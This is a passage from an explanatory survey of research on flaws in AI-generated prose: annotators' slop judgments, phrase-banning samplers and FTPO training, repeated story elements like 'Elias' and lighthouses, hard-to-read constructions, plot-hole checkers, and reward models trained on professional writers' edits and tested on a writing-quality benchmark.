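Shaib and colleagues then tested which categories predicted that a text would be judged slop. All seven did in the pooled data, and irrelevance was the strongest predictor, followed by low density and tone. In news articles, the significant problems were incoherence, poor tone, low density, irrelevance and bias, while in the short answers they were factual errors and bad structure. This makes sense, because someone looking up a fact will mind a wrong answer more than a clumsy sentence.

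The annotators differed from one another even more than the two kinds of text did. Low density, irrelevance, factual errors and bias all counted towards one annotator's verdicts, while only wordiness significantly predicted another's. No category significantly predicted the verdicts of the third, who marked about ten passages per text; the second marked about three. The editors worked from the same guide and met to discuss how to apply it, so unclear instructions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. They seem to have disagreed about how much each flaw matters.

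### Language models with the same guide

The researchers also gave the guide to three language models, GPT-5, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and asked them whether each text was slop. The models called between 3% and 8% of the texts slop, while people called about 35% slop. The models' agreement with the human verdicts was close to zero, but the human annotators hardly agreed with one another either, so no model could have agreed closely with all of them.

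Finding the faulty passages is a fairer test, because people agreed on which passages were faulty. GPT-5 did badly. At most 16% of the text it marked had also been marked by people, and it found less than 20% of what people had marked. Showing it up to five worked examples hardly helped.

When the researchers asked GPT-5 about one category at a time, it marked something in 80% of the news articles, close to the 82% in which people did. However, it marked 374 passages where people had marked 135. They were mostly the wrong ones, and they covered only 3% of the text that people had marked. Its explanations were often compliments, and they used the phrase "the article stays focused" 56 times. A much smaller model trained on human marks was more accurate, but only about a third of what it marked matched the human marks.

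Models did better on the LAMP paragraphs. Given five examples, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached a precision of 0.46, not far below the 0.57 that the writers achieved with one another. The task may have been easier, because LAMP has an edit about every 27 words, while the news articles have a marked passage about every 118 words. A model that underlined LAMP paragraphs at random would hit an edited passage fairly often. All of these models are now out of date, so their failures are better evidence of how hard the task was in 2024 and 2025 than of what a current model can do.

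### From marks to a score

Trained editors are thus good at identifying what kinds of flaws a text has and where they are, but much less good at combining those flaws into an overall score. In LAMP, the correlation between a paragraph's starting score and the amount of text the writer changed was only −0.31, so the amount of editing accounted for about a tenth of the variation in scores.

People judge writing more consistently when they can compare versions. The writers who ranked three versions of the same LAMP paragraph reached an agreement of 0.505 on a scale from 0 to 1, where three people ranking at random would average about 0.33. That is moderate, but well above the near-chance agreement on slop. A yes-or-no verdict also requires a threshold, and two editors who see the same flaws may set it differently.

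A rubric reward can't leave the weighing open in this way, because whoever writes the rubric fixes the weights in advance. The three copy-editors would probably have chosen three different sets. A draft that is worse than another in every category loses under any weights, but when two drafts have different flaws, the weights can decide the winner, as they did with Hypereides and Demosthenes.

An editing tool can avoid the problem by not scoring. The one in *Science or Slop?* (2026) revises AI-written scientific papers using definitions of six bad patterns and a list of places where they may occur. The editing model's instructions are to treat each place as a candidate for repair, and to leave it alone if the repair would add text that the argument doesn't need.

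## Finding and removing flaws by machine

A program can find some of the flaws in AI prose by counting, without a judge or an editor's guide. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, had language models write 2,000 pieces each from story prompts on Reddit. They then compared how often each word or short phrase occurred there and in human writing:

frequency ratio = frequency in the model's text ÷ frequency in human text

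The human word frequencies came from a word-frequency database, and the phrase frequencies from Reddit stories and Project Gutenberg books. In stories by Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, the name "Elara" appeared 85,513 times as often as in human text, and "unsettlingly" 3,833 times as often. "Heart hammered ribs", which stands for phrases like "her heart hammered against her ribs" with the common short words removed, appeared 1,192 times as often. Models from the same family overuse much the same words, but these words differ between families, so a list made for one family may not suit another.

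A high ratio means that a model writes something far more often than people do, but that doesn't make it a flaw. There is nothing wrong with the name Elara, whose ratio is enormous mainly because people hardly ever use it. Even if one in every hundred of Gemma's words were "Elara", the ratio would mean that people write it less than once in eight million words. By contrast, some models used "It's not X, it's Y", which many readers now take as a sign of AI, only about 6 times as often as people did. The ratio also misses any flaw that models share with people. If people write "cold as ice" as often as a model does, its ratio is 1, and the ratio won't reveal the cliché in the flawed bakery passage.

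### Backing up and trying again

The crude way to stop a model from writing a word is to forbid the word's first token, which may be the whole word or a fragment of it. But if "catatonic" splits into "cat" and "atonic", forbidding "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token.

The Antislop sampler instead waits until the whole banned phrase has appeared. It then goes back to the phrase's first token, multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), and draws again. The strength of the ban, s, ranges from 0 (no ban) to 1 (a complete ban).

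Suppose "tapestry" is on the list, s is 0.2, and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.0005. The ban divides 0.99 by 100, which leaves 0.0099, still about 20 times the probability of "Mural". The sampler ignores any candidate with less than a tenth of the leader's probability, so "Tapestry" is the only word left to choose.

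This way of allowing exceptions takes little computation and no taste, but it would probably treat the story of Marta's family oddly. When Marta repeats her father's "It was cold as ice" at the end, the story so far makes those words very likely, and a weak ban might well let them through. When her father first says them, plenty of other words would do, so the sampler would probably replace them. The sampler allows a cliché when the model has no likely alternative, but only in some of those cases does the writer have a good reason to use one.

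The sampler is also slow because it keeps discarding text. It cut writing speed by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

### Training the phrases out

To avoid this cost, Paech and colleagues trained the model itself to avoid the phrases. Their method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), learns from the places where the sampler had to back up. One example starts with a story that has reached "Once upon a time, Princess". The rejected token is "Elara", and the acceptable ones are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". Training adjusts the model's logits, which are the raw scores that it converts into probabilities, so as to reduce this loss:

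loss = P + aT + bN

- P is the preference term. It is large while "Elara" outscores the alternatives, and an alternative stops contributing once it leads by a set margin. The default margin is 2, which makes the alternative about 7.4 times as likely as "Elara".
- T penalises the logits of "Elara" and the alternatives for moving away from their original values, after a small free allowance.
- N does the same for every other token in the vocabulary, with no allowance.

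The constants a and b set the weights of the two penalties. Without the margin, training eliminated 98% of the banned patterns, but the model's writing score fell from 67.8 to 19.6 out of 100.

They compared FTPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that raises the probability of a preferred continuation and lowers that of a rejected one. DPO lacks FTPO's cut-off and protects the rest of the vocabulary less. The table gives the results for Gemma. GPT-5 scored the writing quality of 1,000 pieces per version, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the long stories.

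| Version of Gemma | Patterns on the list | Reduction in banned patterns | Writing quality | Long stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 67.8 | 51.3 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 |

FTPO worked better than DPO. It removed about 90% of the banned patterns and kept writing quality near the baseline. DPO lowered quality by 6 to 15 points according to Paech and colleagues, although the scores in the table show a drop of 5 to 13.

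But FTPO changed the model's score in the quality column by about a point at most, even though the model stopped using most of several thousand stock phrases. A second model, Mistral Small, gained only 1.7 points after losing 89% of its patterns. If these phrases were a large part of what is wrong with AI prose, removing them should have raised the scores more.

The judge, GPT-5, may be part of the reason. It marked mostly the wrong passages when Shaib and colleagues asked it to find slop, so it may penalize stock phrases much less than an editor would. Paech and colleagues say that human raters should repeat the test. The replacements may also have been no better, since a model that can't write "her heart hammered against her ribs" can convey fear with another stock phrase that isn't on the list. Either way, this is decent evidence that removing flaws doesn't produce merits, but weak support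 for the other half of the claim, that removing flaws makes bad writing noticeably better. The scores are averages, so improvement in the worst stories might not show.

### The same story again

Some flaws are visible only across many texts. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave each of four models five similar prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each. Of the resulting 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words, which include "lighthouse" (in 51% of the stories), "keeper" (48%), "Elias" (26.5%) and "baker".

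An editor who received one story about Elias and his lighthouse would have no reason to object to the name or the setting. The flaw is that both recur in stories written for other people. A judge that scores one draft at a time against a rubric would miss this repetition too, however well it assesses quality.

Hamilton and Mimno tried to find out where the name "Elias" came from. It isn't common in fiction, and was about 900 times as frequent in the AI stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. They then searched OLMo 3's training data, which is public. The 11 words were rare in the ordinary web text. They were somewhat more common in the stories used for post-training, but only 3,053 of those 78,958 stories contained any of them. Even there, "Elias" occurred 53 times per million words, compared with 2,428 in the stories the models wrote.

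The words became more common at each stage of post-training. They appeared in 3.0% of the stories that OLMo learned to imitate, 8.0% of those in the preference data, and 10.9% of those in the reinforcement learning data. This suggests that the model picked up the words from a small number of stories and that training on preferences made their use habitual. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the other stories, and that this leaves characters like the lonely lighthouse keeper. That's plausible, but to test it properly, someone would have to retrain the model without those 3,053 stories and see whether Elias disappears.

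Banning 11 words would be easy, but AI stories also have similar plots. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) gave people three stories written from the same prompt and asked which of two was closer in plot to the third. When the third story was by an AI and the other two were by a human and a different AI, people picked the other AI's story 91% of the time.

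An automatic method that agreed with the human answers 82% of the time let the researchers compare ten models. Even when the third story was by a human, another human's story was the closer one only 31% of the time. This is because AI stories gather somewhere in the middle of the human stories, which differ from one another in many directions. Neither telling the models what to avoid nor raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model pick unlikely words more often, helped much. A model that has learned to write "Nadia" instead of "Elara" may therefore still tell the same story.

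A judge that has seen a great deal of AI writing can spot these habits from one text by comparing it with what it has seen before. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text with no list of possible sources. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones.

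A developer could ask such a judge whether a draft reads like AI and penalise the draft if it does. But many of the clues aren't flaws. According to Desai and colleagues, the models recognised Gemini's writing partly by its clichés and stacked adjectives, which an editor would remove, but they recognised Claude's opinion pieces by their accurate detail and their fairness to the other side. A penalty for sounding like Claude would therefore also teach a model to be less accurate and less fair.

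### Sentences that are hard to read

Here is a flaw that most lists lack:

> The flour delivery invoice Marta shelved bit the bakery by Friday.

The sentence contains no cliché, padding or grammatical error. It means that Marta put off paying for the flour and the bakery ran out by Friday, but most readers would have to read it twice. An editor using the seven LAMP categories might call it awkward phrasing, which is true but doesn't tell a model what to change.

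The hard-to-read constructions that Clark, Martin and Mahowald measured in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* include not only verbs made out of nouns, such as "calendar it", but also:

- clauses that leave out "that", as in "the invoice Marta shelved";
- three or more nouns in a row, as in "horror movie soundtrack generator";
- lifeless things that do what only living things do, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail";
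- pairs of words that never occur together in a large sample of human text;
- long distances between words that belong together grammatically.

The researchers collected chats, coding sessions and essays from up to 14 models. They translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which roughly keeps the meaning but changes the wording, to see whether the models could have written more simply. Most of the difficult constructions became rarer, especially in chats and coding sessions. Machine translation tends to make any text plainer, so the comparison with human writing is better evidence. All nine of the leading or nearly leading models used more inanimate subjects and rare word combinations than people did. Most also used more of the other constructions in conversation. The study did not time anyone reading the models' sentences, so it shows that the prose has features known to cause difficulty,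 but not how much they cause.

Clark, Martin and Mahowald suspect that the cause is training on mathematics and code, which rewards a model for right answers whether or not they are pleasant to read. To test part of this idea, they trained a small model to turn records of events into English sentences and penalised it for length. The model learned to drop the optional "that" almost every time, even in phrases that weren't in its training, whereas people include or omit the word depending on what follows. The model still completed its task, so a check for correctness would have found nothing wrong.

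This is a problem for flaw lists, because nearly all of them include padding. A rubric item that penalises needless words is different from a penalty on length, but it also encourages shorter text. If nothing on the list penalises excessive compression, the model could learn to write confusing phrases, such as ones about invoices that "bite" bakeries. The problem doesn't seem to be permanent, since Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer difficult constructions than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons.

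### Contradictions and plot holes

Contradictions ought to be the flaws best suited to a machine, as when a story says that the brother has been in a room at the bakery since three and also that the room is empty. Whether two sentences contradict each other has little to do with taste, and researchers can plant contradictions and check whether a model finds them.

*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) describes a way to plant contradictions in stories. A language model divided each story into three acts, picked a fact from the first, and rewrote the story as though that fact were false. The researchers joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, and kept the result only if most human checkers agreed that it contained a real contradiction. The final set had 207 stories with contradictions and 207 intact ones, averaging 731 words.

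The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly judged whether a story contained a flaw 76% of the time, the same rate as English undergraduates and above the 50% expected from guessing. On stories averaging 2,703 words, no model did better than 61%. People mostly erred by missing flaws, whereas the models often reported flaws that weren't there. For example, they treated a character's bluff as a contradiction or objected to magic in a fairy tale. A reward based on such a judge would discourage stories in which characters lie.

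These models are long out of date, and a more recent checker did much better than people. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that collects suspicious passages, compares them in pairs and quotes both sides of every contradiction it reports. It found 55% of 1,000 errors planted in 200 stories, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found only 17% of the errors. Their low score may reflect the working conditions more than their ability, since they earned a dollar per story and read all 200 in two days. Still, hardly anyone would pay for more careful reading of thousands of training drafts.

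Li and colleagues then asked many models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The checker found 0.11 errors per 10,000 words in GPT-5's stories, 0.52 in Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 0.71 in GPT-4o's. The true figures are probably higher, because the checker misses nearly half of planted errors. The two passages in a contradiction about geography were on average almost a third of the story apart, so a judge that read one page at a time would miss many of these contradictions.

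When real errors are this rare, false alarms become a bigger problem. The test stories contained five planted errors each, which gave the checker plenty of chances to be right. A small trial in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) used prompts from *Lost in Stories*, with no planted errors. An automatic judge reported eight errors in 36 stories, and human readers confirmed four. Thirty-six stories are too few to settle much, but if half of a checker's reports are wrong, they would be a confusing training signal for a model.

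Planting a contradiction in a story creates a question with a correct answer, which prose otherwise lacks. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) prompts a model to finish with yes or no and to quote the conflicting lines. A program can mark that answer. It is hard to imagine the same test for a fresh image, because people would first have to agree that the image was fresh.

### Are readers just tired of Elara?

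Perhaps many AI mannerisms are flaws only because readers meet them so often. A reader who hasn't seen AI name character after character Elara has no reason to dislike the name, and "her voice was barely above a whisper" is a serviceable sentence the first time. If so, a word typical of AI shouldn't bother people who don't know that it is.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) made pairs of scientific abstracts with similar content and length, one of which contained many more of the words that a chatbot overuses. They left out the notorious ones, such as "delve" and "realm". Raters who didn't know the purpose of the study chose the version with more overused words 52.4% of the time, which shows a tiny preference and no sign of dislike.

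"Delve" fared worse in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, reported in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). Raters preferred the plainer abstract when the other had "delve" in its first sentence, but showed no clear preference when the other contained different overused words instead. Juzek and Ward suspect that some raters had heard the jokes about "delve". The sample was small, but both results fit the idea that raters mark a text down because of a word's reputation.

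Readers who see only a few AI texts often like them. Raters in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) found the AI story more enjoyable than the human one in 67% of ratings. Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) preferred AI-improved texts for clarity and excitement, though some said they disliked AI writing. Training in writing may matter more than exposure to AI, since general readers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) preferred the quality of text from a prompted AI, but readers with graduate writing degrees did not.

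The view also predicts that people should like AI prose less as they read more of it, but the evidence points the other way. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), people who used AI writing tools every day were more comfortable reading AI text than less frequent users. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) found that people who knew more about AI were more tolerant of its use in writing. The heaviest user in *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) began the same piece of fan fiction thousands of times over several months, apparently without tiring of it. But people who can't stand AI prose presumably don't use it every day, so these findings may only reflect who keeps using AI. A better test would follow the same readers from their first AI story to their hundredth.

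The overexposure view is probably right about names and favourite words and wrong about much else. Contradictions and sentences that have to be reread are flaws even the first time a reader meets them. Clark, Martin and Mahowald say that readers may get used to the constructions they studied, but think that many of those constructions will stay hard to understand.

A phrase that is a flaw only because it is overused is still a flaw. Editors cut "cold as ice", which is a cliché only because so many people have written it. But because these flaws depend on how often a phrase is used, a list of them goes out of date. A novelist can solve the problem by changing a character's name from "Elara" to "Nadia", but a model that makes the same change for millions of users may make "Nadia" overused too.

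## Reward models trained on expert edits

When a professional writer edits an AI draft, the original and edited versions show what the writer thought was wrong with the draft. A reward model can learn from many such pairs without anyone having to list the flaws.

### Edits compared with choices

Reward models usually learn from readers' choices between separate drafts. Suppose one draft has Marta opening the bakery in the dark, another has her arguing with the flour merchant, and a reader picks the argument. The reader may have preferred its plot, dialogue or length, or disliked a cliché in the other draft, and the choice doesn't show which. Both drafts may also be bad, and Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that readers usually can't reject both.

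Suppose a writer's only edit to a passage is to change "kneaded the dough with her hands, pressing and working it by hand" to "kneaded the dough". The two versions differ only where the writer saw a problem, so plot, characters and setting can't explain why the writer prefers the new one.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested this idea on general questions. They used 32,000 prompts to build several sets of answer pairs for training a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one set, a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, lightly revised the small model's answer. In another, GPT-4-turbo chose between two of the small model's answers. In a third, the small model's answer automatically lost to a new answer by GPT-4-turbo. They trained the small model on each set with the same method. On a test of hard questions, its best score rose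 by 7.65 points with the revisions and by 4.65 with the choices. With the new answers, its best score was 1.70 points lower than before training.

GPT-4-turbo's writing therefore helped when it stayed close to the small model's own answer and hurt when it differed in every way. The advantage over ordinary choices is less certain, because it shrank to 0.6 points on a later version of the test. An AI made these revisions, too, and the questions had nothing to do with literary prose.

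There is more than one way to learn from an edit. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compare three:

- Train the model to imitate the edited text.
- Train it to prefer the edited text to the draft.
- Train it to write drafts that need few changes.

Training a model to imitate edited text works best if that text is good, but a user may fix the worst sentence and stop. Training it to prefer the edited text to the draft only assumes that the edit is an improvement. In tests with simulated users, Misra and colleagues did best by training a model in several ways and then choosing between the results according to how much editing each one needed. Judging literary prose by the amount of editing would probably work badly, since the scores that the LAMP writers gave AI paragraphs were only weakly related to how much the writers changed those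 paragraphs.

### One edited paragraph, four training examples

Chakrabarty and colleagues used a version of LAMP with 1,282 pairs to train their Writing Quality Reward Models. They used 1,000 pairs for training, 67 for adjusting the training settings, and 215 for testing. Each pair provides a preference and the writer's rescaled scores from before and after editing.

One of the paragraphs describes a driver waiting for a phone call during a rainstorm in La Conchita. The writer's cuts include a clause in which the rain drums out a rhythm to match the driver's heartbeat. The score rose from 3.3 to 7.0. This pair becomes four training examples:

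| Type | What the model reads | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | AI draft, then edited version | 2 (the later text is better) |
| Pairwise | Edited version, then AI draft | 1 (the earlier text is better) |
| Scored | AI draft | 3.3 |
| Scored | Edited version | 7.0 |

The pair appears in both orders because a model that always saw the edited version last could get every answer right by picking the last text. The researchers trained some reward models on the 2,000 pairwise examples, some on the 2,000 scored examples, and some on all 4,000.

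These examples leave out much of what the writer recorded, including which words the writer marked and whether the complaint was about a cliché or padding. The reward model has to find the differences without this information.

Unlike a preference, the scores also show how good each version is. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues imagine pairs of answers that deserve 8 and 6 out of 10. A model that already writes at the level of a 9 could get worse by learning to write more like the 8. A score of 7.0 marks the edited rainstorm paragraph as much better than the draft, but still leaves room for improvement.

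### ModernBERT and Llama

The researchers trained two kinds of model. ModernBERT-Large reads text but doesn't write any. It converts a paragraph into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and then converts the vector into a score between 1 and 10. For the scored examples, training reduces the squared error:

loss = (predicted score − writer's score)²

If the model gives the rainstorm draft 5.3 and the edited version 6.0, it scores the draft 2.0 too high and the edited version 1.0 too low. The losses are 4.0 and 1.0, with a mean of 2.5.

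For the pairwise examples, ModernBERT reads both paragraphs together and compares their vectors by cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly they point in the same direction. Here training reduces the cross-entropy:

loss = −ln(probability given to the right answer)

A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, while one that gives it 0.2 has a loss of 1.61. The model trained on all 4,000 examples learns from both losses.

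The other model, Llama 3.1 70B, is much larger and writes its answer as text, such as a preference of 2 or a score of 7. Its loss is the cross-entropy of that text. This is a crude way to learn scores, because the loss depends only on the probability of the right number. If the right score is 3, the loss is the same whether the model puts the remaining probability on 4 or on 9.

Some versions of Llama were also trained on explanations. Two professional writers wrote five examples that explained the strengths and weaknesses of paragraphs by quoting from them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet imitated these to produce explanations for the training data. One explanation praises the plain sentence "Marina's mother slowly emerged from her all-consuming grief" over a comparison with a delicate bloom after a harsh winter. Another criticizes a paragraph for having no distinctive imagery and taking no stylistic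 risks. The explanations therefore cover missing merits as well as flaws. During training, some versions were given the explanation before answering, and others had to write one. None received explanations during testing.

### Five datasets in one benchmark

To test the reward models, Chakrabarty and colleagues combined five existing datasets into the Writing Quality Benchmark. It contains 4,729 judgments about which of two texts is better written, but only 3,344 different pairs, because four of the datasets include every pair in both orders.

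| Dataset | Judgments | Texts | Basis for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | 1,120 | New Yorker paragraphs by well-known authors, and AI versions with the same plot and style | The author's version counts as better |
| Art or Artifice | 144 | New Yorker stories, and AI stories from the same prompts | Three experts ranked them |
| LAMP test set | 1,206 | AI drafts, writers' edits and automatic edits | Three professional writers ranked them |
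| Style Mimic | 300 | Paragraphs by award-winning authors, and imitations by creative-writing graduate students | The author's version counts as better |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | Pairs of AI responses to creative-writing requests | Members of the public voted |

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score about 50%. Skywork is a general-purpose reward model. Pangram is a commercial detector of AI text, which the researchers used as a judge by choosing whichever text it rated less like AI.

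| Judge | Overall | Synthetic Mirror | LAMP | Art or Artifice | LM Arena | Style Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, all examples | 74.3 | 99.8 | 72.6 | 80.6 | 51.0 | 67.3 |
| Best Llama version | 70.2 | 100.0 | 74.9 | 80.5 | 52.8 | 43.0 |
| Pangram | 65.0 | 100.0 | 56.5 | 72.6 | 48.4 | 47.3 |
| o3 | 64.3 | 67.7 | 41.4 | 85.4 | 59.6 | 67.5 |
| Skywork | 60.5 | 90.3 | 54.2 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 34.0 |
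| GPT-4o with five examples | 54.3 | 39.5 | 40.3 | 68.8 | 55.5 | 67.3 |
| o1 | 51.7 | 25.8 | 39.8 | 67.4 | 56.7 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.0 | 31.5 | 39.2 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 40.9 | 7.5 | 37.8 | 56.2 | 55.4 | 47.7 |

ModernBERT's unweighted average across the five datasets is 74.3%, compared with 64.3% for o3, the best general model. ModernBERT's lead comes from two of the datasets. Without Synthetic Mirror, ModernBERT averages 67.9% and o3 63.5%. Without the LAMP test set as well, o3 leads by 70.8% to 66.3%. Training on edits therefore helped ModernBERT a great deal with telling authors from AI and with judging paragraphs of the kind it had trained on, but o3 averaged higher on the other three datasets without that training.

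Llama scored 57.6% overall with pairwise examples alone and 70.2% with explanations added to its input. The version trained only on scores got 47.9%, perhaps because of the crude loss. Surprisingly, the much smaller ModernBERT beat every version of Llama. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the reason may be the loss, or that they adjusted only a small part of Llama but all of ModernBERT.

### General models preferred AI prose

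GPT-4o scored 7.5% on Synthetic Mirror, far below what guessing would produce. It picked the AI version over the published author's 92.5% of the time. Reversing its answers would have made it right that often, so it could evidently tell the two kinds of text apart.

Chakrabarty and colleagues give an example in which a language model compares a paragraph by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux with its own version. Ernaux describes a dinner in a smart restaurant in Tours, where the staff treat her and her father with contempt. In the AI version, the narrator calls the dinner "the precise moment when social class became visible to me". The model prefers its own version and praises its emotional depth. A LAMP editor would probably have cut that phrase as unnecessary exposition.

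The general models also scored about 40% on the LAMP test set, so they usually disagreed with the professional writers about which version was better. A rubric reward based on such a judge could teach a model to restore what an editor had removed.

These models are from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. But the bias persists in some models. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model scored human and AI stories on 11 aspects of creativity without being told who wrote them. Its scores differed significantly from people's on all 11, and it strongly preferred the AI stories.

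### How much of the skill is recognising AI text?

Pangram is an AI-text detector and isn't designed to judge writing quality, but it scored 65.0%, higher than every general model in the table. On Synthetic Mirror it scored 100%. That dataset can't show whether a model is judging quality or just recognizing AI text, because the human text is always the right answer, and nobody compared the two versions to check that it was better. Some current models can identify AI text almost perfectly from a single sample, so they could presumably also score close to 100% on Synthetic Mirror if told to prefer the human version.

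Recognizing the human story also accounts for much of the success on Art or Artifice. Each prompt has one human story and three AI stories, so three of the six pairs compare the human story with an AI one. A judge that got those three right and guessed on the others would score 75% on average. Pangram scored 72.6% and ModernBERT 80.6%, a difference of about six pairs out of 72.

The LAMP test set gives better evidence that ModernBERT does more than detect AI text. Every text in the set began as an AI draft, and ModernBERT scored 72.6%, compared with 56.5% for Pangram, an AI detector. In a later trial, professional writers also tended to prefer the AI revisions that ModernBERT scored highest, even though the alternatives were all AI-written too.

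However, LAMP's training pairs don't separate better writing from more human writing. In every pair, the worse text is purely AI-generated, and a person has edited the better one. Both versions share a plot and characters, so a model can't rank them by those, but it could rank them by signs of human editing. ModernBERT may have learned to detect clichés and padding, or subtler signs of human editing that Pangram misses.

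A developer could test this by adding pairs in which a person made the text worse, for example by putting clichés into a clean AI paragraph. If the reward model still scored the edited version higher, it would be detecting human editing rather than quality. A third of the pairs in the LAMP test set already compare an AI draft with an automatic edit of the same draft. A separate score for those pairs would show how well ModernBERT ranks texts that no person has edited.

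If AI text is usually worse, this may not matter much for filtering out bad AI drafts. It matters more for training, because a model that learns to avoid anything resembling AI may lose good habits along with the clichés.

### When neither text is AI prose

Style Mimic is the only one of the five datasets in which people wrote both texts. The students read 20 samples of an award-winning author's work and a description of the author's style, then recreated a paragraph from a summary of it. ModernBERT ranked the original higher 67.3% of the time. That is clearly better than chance, but o1 scored 68.7% and GPT-4o scored 67.3% when given five examples. The gap between o1 and ModernBERT is about two of the 150 pairs.

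Training on 1,000 edited paragraphs therefore gave no advantage here over five examples in a prompt. It isn't clear that ModernBERT's 67.3% came from the edits. Llama was trained on the same paragraphs, yet six of its seven versions scored 50% or less on Style Mimic, and one scored 35.6%. The four versions that used explanations mentioning missing merits still scored only between 38.6% and 54.3%. If the edits contained a strong signal of what makes good human prose better, more of the models would probably have learned it.

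One pair of passages shows why that lesson might be hard to find in edits. Cheryl Strayed, describing her dying mother's blue eyes, calls them "the color of the sky on the best day of your life". The student compares them to a frozen lake and writes, "The sky lived inside my mother." An editor using the LAMP categories could mark either passage as purple prose, and both repeat the word "blue" several times. Strayed's comparison is arguably better because it is plain and brings in a happiness that the scene lacks, but the student's version has no flaw like the one in "pressing and working it by hand".

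The 67.3% may also understate or overstate ModernBERT's ability to recognize better writing, because Style Mimic always counts the famous author's paragraph as the better one. A good student could sometimes write a better paragraph than the original, and a judge that preferred it would be marked wrong. The general models may have an advantage because their training data may include some of the published paragraphs.

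Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that a model trained only on LAMP "doesn't fully know how to reward higher-quality human writing." To improve it, they added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10.0, and 80 paragraphs from graduate students' work in literary magazines, each scored 7.5. They based these scores on who wrote the paragraphs rather than judging each paragraph individually.

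The retrained ModernBERT gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, while AI models working from only a short prompt had medians between 4.8 and 6.6. The researchers take this as a sign that the reward model generalises, because it had trained on only five of the authors. But every paragraph in its training data that a person had written from scratch scored at least 7.5, so it could have produced the same gap by recognising human prose. The students' imitations had a median of 8.6, so the reward model separated people from AI much more than it separated good writers from the famous authors they were imitating.

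The edit-trained reward model separated texts even less outside literary prose. When Shaib and colleagues applied it to their news articles and short search answers, most scores fell between 5.5 and 7.5, even though copy-editors had called many of the texts slop.

### What other kinds of feedback can teach

ModernBERT's 51.0% on LM Arena is no better than chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the public votes may be noisy, which is surely part of the reason. But the votes can't be pure noise, because o3 predicted 59.6% of them correctly.

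*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer judges on the same 1,959 pairs of AI responses. Six openly available reward models scored between 52.8% and 59.2%, and the best of the paper's own models reached 65.2%. At least some of the voters' preferences are therefore predictable, so noise is a weaker explanation for ModernBERT's failure to predict them. It probably failed because professional writers and voters want different things.

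The EnGRICH model learned from written criticism rather than edits. It had 60,000 pairs of responses with a preference for each, and people had explained their preference in 12,000 of them. The reward model writes a critique of both responses before it chooses. A second model, which learned from the human explanations, lists the points that a good critique of those particular responses ought to make, and then checks which of them the reward model made. The reward for a right choice is

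reward = 1 + λ × 2m ÷ (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of points the critique got right, u the number it missed, e the number it got wrong, and λ the weight given to the critique. A wrong choice earns nothing, however good the critique. Suppose a good critique should make five points, and the model gets three right, misses one and gets one wrong. The fraction is then 6 ÷ 9, or about 0.67.

This is a rubric for the judge's reasons instead of the writer's draft. It avoids part of Isenberg's objection to general norms, because the second model writes a new list for each pair after reading both responses. On the LM Arena pairs, the model scored 65.2% with this reward and 61.9% when the researchers rewarded it only for choosing correctly. The gain disappeared when they stopped the second model from improving its lists during training. The criticism seems to have helped, but the gain was modest,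 and the test didn't include human prose, since both responses in each pair come from AI.

*LitBench* (2025) is a more relevant competitor for human prose. It trains reward models on the public's preferences between stories that people wrote, and its best reward model picked the preferred story 78% of the time. Detecting AI text wouldn't help with these pairs, so the model must have learned something else about which stories people like. The figure isn't comparable with the 67.3% on Style Mimic, where the texts are single paragraphs and both writers are skilled. A reward model can reach 78% by separating good stories from weak ones and still be unable to tell which of two excellent stories is better.

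## Revising AI drafts with an edit-trained reward model

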